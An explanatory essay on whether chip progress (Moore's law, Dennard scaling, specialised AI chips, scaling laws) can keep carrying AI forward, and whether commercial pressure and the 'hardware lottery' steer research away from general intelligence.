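# Can hardware progress sustain AI advances, and does commercial pressure divert research from general intelligence?

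## Two questions about AI progress, and the terms they use

Most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which are programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text, images and other data, using specialised chips in large data centres. The amount of arithmetic has grown several-fold a year, and private companies now pay for most of that growth.

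This arrangement raises two questions. The first is whether the supply of computing power can keep growing, at a price someone will pay, for long enough to sustain the advances in AI. The second is whether commercial pressure draws research away from general intelligence, the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. The companies that pay for computing power face this pressure because they have to win customers, keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

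The two questions are connected because money, chips and research affect one another. Companies that sell AI services buy chips with part of their revenue and with money from investors who hope for later revenue. The available chips run some research methods far faster than others, so researchers tend to get their best results from methods that suit the chips. Good results attract customers, whose payments buy more chips, and chipmakers design the next generation around the methods their buyers already use.

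Personal computers went through a similar loop. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which large sales made each generation of general-purpose processors faster and cheaper, while existing software kept running on the new machines. Interest in developing alternative designs faded, even when they were better for particular jobs, because they could not run that software. In AI the demand comes from language models, which learn to predict and produce text. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on the chip company Nvidia's blog, reports a 2023 talk in which the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the growth of these models was "setting the pace for us in the hardware industry".

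The loop in which AI revenue funds more hardware, and hardware enables further advances, can break at more than one point. If chips stop getting cheaper, each further advance costs more, and whether hardware can sustain progress depends on how much customers will pay. If customers mostly want narrow products, the revenue that funds the hardware may pull researchers away from general ones.

### Moore's law and the things people confuse it with

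Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. It grew out of a point about manufacturing cost in Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on one piece of semiconductor spreads the cost of that piece over more of them, but past a certain point, crowded chips are faulty so often that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore minimizes the cost of each one. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it was doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

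In 1975 Moore slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, that multiplies the number of components on a chip by 32, while yearly doubling multiplies it by about 1,000. Nothing in physics guarantees either rate. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the prediction became a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the industry adopted it as a target and set its engineers to meet it.

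Whether Moore's law still holds depends on how strictly one reads it. In 2011 the National Research Council found that growth in transistors per chip "continues unabated". Hennessy and Patterson compared Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 rate, a doubling every two years, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019). They dated the start of a slowdown to around 2000 and found that Intel's processors were roughly 15-fold behind Moore's rate by 2018. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because transistor counts can keep growing exponentially while taking longer than two years to double.

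People also use "Moore's law" to refer to growth in chip speed, price-performance or total compute. All of these have at times risen with transistor counts, but any of them can change without the others.

Chip speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second. For AI chips the usual unit is FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Merritt's post uses the popular definition of Moore's law, a doubling of performance every two years. But the National Research Council shows that around 2004, growth in the performance of a single processor slowed from about 100-fold per decade to about twofold, while the number of transistors per chip kept multiplying.

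Chip speed can also improve faster than transistors do. Dally credited Nvidia's engineers with a 1,000-fold gain in the speed of a single chip on AI work over ten years, of which smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more elaborate instructions 12.5, and a technique for simplifying the numbers inside a model 2. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the largest factor comes from less precise arithmetic, where an operation on 8-bit numbers does less work than one on 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, but many other programs would not.

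Price-performance is a chip's computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of its price. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one but costs twice as much, price-performance stays the same, however many transistors the new chip has.

Total compute is the amount of computing work done or available, and a company can double it by buying twice as many of the same chip. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore reports separate growth rates for the compute used to train the largest language models (about fivefold a year) and for chip performance per dollar (about 1.5-fold a year). If Moore's law slowed, increasing compute would become more expensive, but compute could keep growing as long as someone paid for more chips and the electricity to run them.

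### Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel chips

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and in principle a chip could hold more of them without running hotter. The rule behind this is called Dennard scaling. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how a transistor behaves when all its dimensions and its voltage are reduced by the same factor, κ (kappa). They tested the rule with κ = 5 by building transistors with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they rescaled the smaller device's voltages and currents by five, its measured behaviour closely matched that of the larger one.

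The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the arithmetic for κ = 1.4, the typical step from one generation of chips to the next:

- Each transistor takes up about half the area (1/κ²), so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each one switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip's clock, which sets the rhythm of its operations, can run 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switching uses about 2.7 times less energy (1/κ³). The energy depends on the electrical capacitance, which falls by κ, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by κ².

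The power that a square millimetre of chip consumes, and has to shed as heat, is the number of transistors on it, times the energy per switching, times the switchings per second:

κ² × 1/κ³ × κ = 1

So power density stays the same. Under this rule, each generation could bring twice the transistors and a faster clock for the same power and about the same cost. But the National Research Council notes that power density in real processors kept rising, and that their supply voltage stayed at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s while the transistors shrank.

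This result depends on the voltage falling. If the voltage stays constant, the energy per switching falls only by κ, and the same product comes to κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ², so each generation would produce about twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even at the old clock speed, the heat would rise 1.4-fold. Dennard and colleagues had already found that one property, the way current tails off as a transistor turns off, does not scale. At low voltages a transistor that should be off therefore leaks current, and in the 2000s this leakage kept engineers from lowering voltages much further.

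The National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011) explains that designers had made matters worse by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed. It puts the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts. The National Research Council dates the failure of Dennard scaling to about 2004, when higher clock speeds became impractical, whereas Hennessy and Patterson say the scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012.

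Transistors were still getting smaller and more numerous, so designers began using them to put several simpler processors on one chip, each running at a modest speed, and to divide the work among them. This is parallel computing, and it helps only with work that can be divided. According to Amdahl's law, the steps that have to run one after another limit the gain from extra processors. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that 64 processors give only about a 35-fold speed-up when just 1% of the running time is sequential.

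The other response was to build chips for one kind of work. Neural networks suit this approach because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and a chip can compute the entries of the result in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, work this way. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service since 2015, went further and devoted a large part of the chip to a grid that performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson report that it is 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient, on a weighted average of six tasks from Google's data centres.

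Chips thus affect the direction of research. Methods that consist mainly of large matrix multiplications get faster with every new generation of specialized chips, while methods that need long chains of dependent steps have to run on general-purpose processors, which Hennessy and Patterson found were getting only a few percent faster each year.

### Training, inference and effective compute

Developers use computing power for training and inference. Training sets a model's adjustable numbers. For example, a developer feeds the model billions of sentences and corrects the numbers each time it predicts the next word badly. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with use, so a popular product can tie up chips that researchers want. Training and inference can also use different chips.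 Hennessy and Patterson note that inference regularly uses whole numbers of only 4, 8 or 16 bits, while training generally needs floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days.

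Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. If training a model to a given test score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year, and a better training method takes a third as much this year, efficiency has tripled.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. A company that uses four times the compute of the base year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. The figure does not show how much each factor contributed. One company might get its factor of twelve almost entirely from buying chips and another almost entirely from better methods, and only the first depends heavily on the hardware trend. The efficiency gain also depends on the result chosen for the comparison, because a new method may help a great deal with mathematics and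 hardly at all with translation.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

People often mean different things by general intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two working definitions account for much of the disagreement.

One definition of general intelligence is based on breadth, so a system is more general the more kinds of task it can do at about human level, regardless of how it came to do them. A system that can draft contracts, write software, read X-rays and plan a delivery route counts as broad, even if its developers trained it on millions of examples of each task.

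The other definition is based on learning efficiency, so a system is more general if it needs less practice to do an unfamiliar task. One way to measure this is to count the attempts it needs to play a game with unfamiliar rules as well as a person does. The broad system in the example above might need a million attempts, while a much smaller system might need ten but still be unable to write a letter.

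The answer to the question about commercial pressure can depend on the definition used. Customers want many different tasks done, so a company seeking revenue has an obvious reason to make its systems broader, but a less direct reason to make them learn efficiently. If collecting more examples of those tasks is cheaper than finding out how to learn from fewer, the company may never work on the harder problem of efficient learning. Commercial pressure could also encourage that work, since a system that learns a new customer's business in an afternoon would be worth a lot of money.

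### What "diverts" can mean

The statement that commercial pressure diverts research from general intelligence can express three separate claims.

Diverting research can mean that less effort goes to general intelligence, as when researchers who would have studied how machines learn instead tune a shopping assistant. This claim should specify whether effort is measured in people, money or compute, and whether it refers to a share or a total. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 80 of them working on general intelligence, and grows to 1,000, with 300 on general intelligence. The share falls from 80% to 30%, but the number of people working on it almost quadruples. People could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether research had been diverted.

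Diverting research can mean that effort goes to fewer approaches. Research diversity measures how evenly researchers spread their work over topics and methods, and how different those topics and methods are from one another. If ten laboratories with ten different methods all switch to large language models, the total effort on general intelligence might double even as research diversity collapses. The worry is that if the shared method stalls, few people would have an alternative ready, and the available chips might not run it well.

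Diversion can also mean that general intelligence arrives later than it would have without commercial pressure. This is the hardest claim to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if governments, universities or patient donors had paid for the research instead, or if no one had. It does not follow from the claims about effort and diversity. A smaller share of a much larger budget, spent on a single method, could still bring general intelligence sooner if that method works. If the method fails, the field could end up further behind than it would have with a smaller, more varied programme, even after a large increase in effort.

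## The view that more computing power will carry AI forward

Some researchers believe AI will keep improving as long as it gets more computing power. They first based this view on the size of the brain, later on the history of AI methods, and since 2020 mostly on measurements of language models.

### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the argument from the brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, some ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the equivalent work came to:

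1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take a computer running at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), the usual measure of computer speed at the time. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

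Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, in which case the figures agree. But he offered no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

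Moravec based his date on hardware prices. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their hardware cost about $1,000. Computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The date depends heavily on which doubling time continues. Robotics programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, almost 18 doublings short of the target. They would reach it in about 2016 at one doubling a year, but not until 2033 at one every two years.

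Moravec used the same reasoning to explain why AI had disappointed. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money, kept working on machines of about 1 MIPS. Once their machines began to double in speed every year, programs started to read text and recognise speech. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, disagreed, believing that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it was the typical researcher's, he suggested, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

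The forecast has been fairly accurate on raw speed. A single data-centre AI chip now performs several hundred trillion operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. But the chip costs far more than $1,000, and its low-precision multiplications are not equivalent to general-purpose instructions. The target is also uncertain. Moravec's estimate rose from one trillion operations per second in 1974 to ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion in 1998, as he changed his method from counting switching operations to counting neurons and then to comparing volumes.

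Moravec's assumption about spending was wrong, since companies now pay billions of dollars for machines that train AI models. His article already contained a possible reason for such spending, which is that a trained program can be copied. He therefore expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning and cheap ones to run the result.

Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000 went back to the mechanical calculators of 1900. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar series to argue that electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each continued the growth when the previous technology reached its limits. On this view, which he called the law of accelerating returns, another technology would take over when Moore's law ended. But past transitions do not show that the next technology is ready. Moravec expected components based on quantum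 interference to start replacing conventional transistors in chips by about 2008, and mainstream chips still use conventional transistors.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argued from the same trend in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods able to use more computing power overtake those that rely on human knowledge. He wrote that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But he argued that far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton named two methods that can use it: search, which tries out many possible moves or solutions, and learning, which adjusts a program in response to data or experience.

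He gave four examples:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue won in 1997 with massive search on special hardware.
- Go followed about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later used even less human knowledge and did better still.
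- In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers keep having to learn it at the expense of work they are proud of. He wrote that building in knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but that it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

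Sutton's examples support a more limited claim than some readers take from them. He picked cases in which heavy computation worked better than built-in human knowledge, and he did not count the projects that used heavy computation and failed. Even his vision example includes some human knowledge, because the winning networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. His argument also depends on the cost of computing continuing to fall. If it falls more slowly, built-in knowledge keeps its advantage for longer.

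It is also unclear how far the essay supports today's language models. They learn from huge amounts of data, as Sutton recommended, but the data is mostly text in which people recorded what they had already discovered. Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain human discoveries.

### What scaling laws measure

Neither Moravec nor Sutton could say how much improvement a given amount of computing power would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI offered a formula for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. When the other resources were not holding a model back, its loss fell with training compute (C) roughly as:

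loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the same figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). By his rounding, halving the loss takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as much data or a model with about 8,000 (2¹³) times as many adjustable numbers.

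Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should instead grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, using about the same compute and much more text. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

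The Chinchilla results also changed the shape of the curve. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve bends, so each further improvement takes more computing power than it would under a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explains the bend by including a minimum loss that no model can get below, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

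The percentage fall in total loss understates a model's improvement, because no model can reduce its loss below a certain floor. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a fall to 1.9 is only 5% of the total but a third of the removable loss.

### Why the same curve encourages some people and worries others

Optimists and sceptics mostly accept these curves. They disagree about how much a small fall in loss is worth.

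Ord estimates that OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. On the 2020 formula, a 70-fold increase lowers loss by about 19%. Optimists point to what the models gained from each increase. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, expresses surprise that such an increase in size had not led to diminishing returns, and predicts that networks will show new abilities as they grow. Sceptics object that each noticeable improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the last.

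A small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in ability because loss is an average over many words. Suppose a training text contains a 100-word solution to a mathematics problem, and only the final answer is hard to predict. A model that learns to get the answer right can solve the problem, but its average loss over the 100 words barely changes. A model can also lower its loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting stock phrases, which is of little use.

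In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that error falls as a power law when compute grows, which experiments can refute. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment can refute the strong version, because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. The optimists' main hope, that more compute will produce new abilities, therefore has much less precise support than the power law that inspired it.

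### The argument from diminishing returns

The sceptics would be right if each improvement cost so much more than the previous one that people stopped paying, even if scaling still worked.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made this argument for neural networks in general. They first argued from theory that the compute needed for training grows with the size of the network multiplied by the number of examples. Large networks work best when they have more adjustable numbers than examples, so the network has to grow with the data, and doubling the data roughly quadruples the compute. Statistical theory also implies that halving the error takes at least four times the data, and therefore at least 16 times the compute.

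They attribute this demand for computing power to the flexibility that makes neural networks useful. In a simulation, they looked for 10 relevant factors among 1,000 candidates. A method given the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a flexible method using all 1,000 needed 1,500. Penalising unnecessary factors cut that to 175 but reduced computation by much less.

Real systems needed more compute than the theoretical minimum. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers and compared the compute and error of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 15,000 times. Differences in compute explained 43% of the variation in performance.

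*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* concluded in 2020 that progress along these lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", and that researchers would need much more efficient methods. The forecast of rising costs was right. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this spending also shows that companies were willing to pay far more than most people would have guessed in 2020.

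Ord objects more to how steeply the compute requirement rises as loss falls than to the amount of compute each result takes. Better methods reduce that amount, but he argues that they do not make the rise less steep. If a new method cuts the compute for every result to a third, halving the loss from there still takes about a million times as much. He treats such extreme inefficiency as a hint that much better approaches may exist, since people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet.

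Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that scale predicts usefulness. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she calls the relationship between training compute and performance highly uncertain and rapidly changing. For example, the language model Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many adjustable parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public ranking of language models. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss in pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, and not how well it will do useful tasks.

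These comparisons show that a larger model is not necessarily better. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a developer can also use compute to train a small model for longer on more text, in line with the Chinchilla result. They also do not show what would happen if someone applied the newer methods to a larger model.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025), who works on making neural networks run efficiently, starts from the premise that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. For years, he argues, chips also improved exponentially, so developers got steady progress at roughly steady cost. He thinks this ended around 2018, when GPUs stopped delivering more performance per dollar. Since then, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Moving data around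 a chip is also a growing burden, because arithmetic improves faster than memory does. In December 2025, Dettmers wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

His conclusion about AGI also depends on a demanding definition that includes physical work, for which he thinks training data is too expensive to collect. His claim that chips have plateaued since 2018 is easier to check. It conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, unless most of that growth comes from the one-off features on Dettmers's list. In that case, the estimate could be right about past growth but a poor basis for predicting future growth.

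### How the scalers reply

Many people who favour scaling accept that returns diminish. Ord explains their reasoning more fully than most sceptics do. When the scaling laws appeared, training runs were small compared with what a large company could afford, so spending could grow by a factor of thousands before money ran out. A technology that might replace more than half of human labour could justify enormous spending. Revenue may also grow much faster than technical scores, because a slightly more reliable system can be worth far more to a customer. And if AI systems become able to do AI research, scaling only has to last until they can find better methods themselves. Dettmers rejects this last argument because he expects self-improving systems to face the same diminishing returns as human researchers.

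Others reply that developers are wasting much of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a response to Dettmers by Dan Fu, a vice-president at the company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of 2025 were built on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest chips. He and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

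Higher utilisation would give a limited, one-time gain. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply compute by five, which lowers loss by about 8% on the 2020 formula. There is more room for improvement in inference, and some evidence that developers are using it. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

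The most important reply is that developers have found other ways to use compute. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Another is to use more compute at inference, so that the model works through more steps before it answers. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on difficult school mathematics rose smoothly with both training compute and inference compute. Both methods kept producing gains, whether or not the returns from larger models were shrinking.

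The charts show compute on logarithmic axes, so here too each further gain requires many times more compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the share of problems o1 solved from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about a third to about two-thirds.

Developers had done so little reinforcement learning that, at first, they could improve models by scaling it up with little additional compute. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, using ten times as much raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, so the early gains are a poor guide to how much compute later ones will need.

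Both camps still have support. Epoch AI's overview, with entries up to November 2026, states that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, it is obviously true at some level that larger models with more compute get better, but making that happen is harder than it sounds. Scaling inference is also difficult because its cost grows with use, so it lasts only while better answers are worth the extra cost to users.

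## The view that chip progress depends on the direction of research

Moravec and Sutton treated the falling price of computing power as independent of AI research. Other writers argue that AI research also affects chip progress. Engineers now make AI chips faster mainly by designing them for the methods that researchers use, and customers who want those methods pay for the next generation of chips. If they are right, changing the direction of research could slow chip progress. Existing chips could also discourage researchers from changing direction.

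### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, measured Nvidia's thousandfold gain by peak speed at inference. The K20X, from 2012, performed about 4 trillion operations per second, and the H100, about ten years later, performed about 4,000 trillion. The gain is the product of four factors, so their shares add up to 100% only on a logarithmic scale. Better manufacturing, for example, contributed a factor of 2.5, and its share is log 2.5 ÷ log 1,000, or about 13%.

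| Source of the gain | Factor | Share (log scale) | What a model needs in order to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% | Tolerance of rounding errors |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | Work that consists mostly of matrix multiplication |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | Nothing in particular |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | Zeros in half its weights, in a fixed pattern |

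A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do long multiplication, by combining every digit of one with every digit of the other, so numbers half as long take about a quarter of the energy to multiply. Nvidia went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones, which gave two fourfold gains. Epoch AI notes that weather models and fluid simulations need high precision, unlike neural networks, so supercomputers have traditionally used 64-bit numbers for them.

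More complex instructions reduce the energy a chip spends on preparation. Before each calculation, a GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices at once, performing 128 multiplications and additions for 110 picojoules plus the same 30 for preparation. The energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. A program gets this saving only if its work comes in blocks that the matrix instruction can handle.

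Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of the weights (adjustable numbers) in a neural network are close to zero, and Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that they could remove most of the connections without losing accuracy. But the remaining weights were scattered irregularly, and chips work best on regular patterns. Nvidia's solution requires developers to change the model to suit the chip, by setting two of every four weights to zero and retraining the network to make up for the loss.

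Any program can benefit from the 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing. The other three factors, which together give a 400-fold gain, come from adapting chips and neural networks to each other.

### Newer and independent estimates

These figures come from the chips' maker and describe peak speed. Real programs run more slowly. The last step also counts multiplications the chip skipped as if it had performed them.

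In a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally extended the breakdown to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. He put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, according to the transcript (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). Number formats contributed a factor of 32, manufacturing 3 and sparsity 2. Another factor of 2 came from joining two dies (pieces of silicon) and calling the result one GPU, which Dally admitted was a bit of a cheat. These factors multiply to 384, which leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions. Manufacturing's share is still about 13%.

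Comparing the two breakdowns shows that Nvidia got its latest fivefold gain mostly from shorter numbers, which doubled the speed, and a second die, which doubled it again. Manufacturing added only about 20%. Slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024) confirm that Blackwell consists of two dies, each as large as chipmaking machines can print. Nvidia's first published benchmark results for Blackwell show a gain of up to fourfold over the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results* notes that the new chip also had more memory and used 4-bit numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its design.

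Nvidia tailored the next version, Blackwell Ultra, even more closely to one kind of model, the Transformer. Most language models are Transformers, which use a step called attention to work out which earlier words matter for the next one. Nvidia doubled the speed of certain operations in attention and claims that this makes attention up to twice as fast, but a method without attention gains much less.

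The size of each factor depends on how one assigns the gains. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication, attributed a factor of only 4 to shorter numbers, because 8 bits is a quarter of 32, and a factor of 100 to chip design.

Epoch AI's data suggests a larger role for general improvements than Dally's breakdown does. The H100 performs 8-bit operations about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones, which implies about 66 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 17 times as many as the K20X. The thousandfold gain is therefore also roughly 17 × 30 × 2. The factor of 17 accounts for about 40% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and would help many programs that do ordinary arithmetic in parallel.

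Dally's factor for manufacturing is smaller because he measured it by energy efficiency, whereas the factor of 17 also includes gains from using more transistors and more electricity. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, found both trends in about 4,000 processors released since 2000. They considered smaller transistors essential to the growth in transistor counts, and found that the power limit of leading GPUs had risen from about 150 to 300 watts.

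*Defying Moore*, an article in a computer science magazine, supports Dally's view that manufacturing now contributes little. It models a move from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing, which are names for successive generations of smaller transistors. Arithmetic would become 14.5 times as fast, but memory would not speed up. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for memory and 10% on other delays, the gain is about:

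1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The conventional expectation for three generations is an eightfold improvement. The article also describes a specialised 12-nanometre chip that, in simulation, was slightly faster on average than the much more advanced H100, although it was slower at training a language model. Nobody had built the chip, so its advantage remains an estimate.

### The hardware lottery

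If chips suit some methods much better than others, researchers may choose methods for that reason. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that an idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, a way to calculate how each weight should change, in the 1960s and reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. By 1989, they had combined it with convolutional networks, which are used for images. But deep neural networks won wide acceptance only about two decades later. General-purpose processors of the time handled one instruction after another and moved data through a single channel to memory, which made it impractical to train networks with many layers.

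Some engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of these machines were suited to programs that reason with logical rules, then the mainstream of AI, as were the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog. One parallel computer, the Connection Machine, lost support when US military research funding dried up, and its maker went bankrupt. A few chips for neural networks also appeared, but sales were too low to pay for repeated redesigns.

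GPUs, which were made for video games, solved the problem by accident. Players bought them in large numbers, and in the 2000s researchers found that they were also good at training neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with GPUs. Hooker says they needed four, while The Next Platform gives 48 for Nvidia's version.

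Hardware probably does not explain the whole delay. Dally gives a similar history but adds that large collections of training images became available only in the late 2000s. Researchers with faster chips in 1990 would still have lacked the data.

Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, which are image-recognition networks meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, even when the object rotates. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that the networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that specialised chips can put a new idea at a disadvantage, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

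*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers of text-generating models may keep improving Transformers because the chips suit them, while neglecting text diffusion, which typically refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. It also argues that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well. For example, when GPUs made deep neural networks practical, the field advanced faster because many researchers switched to them.

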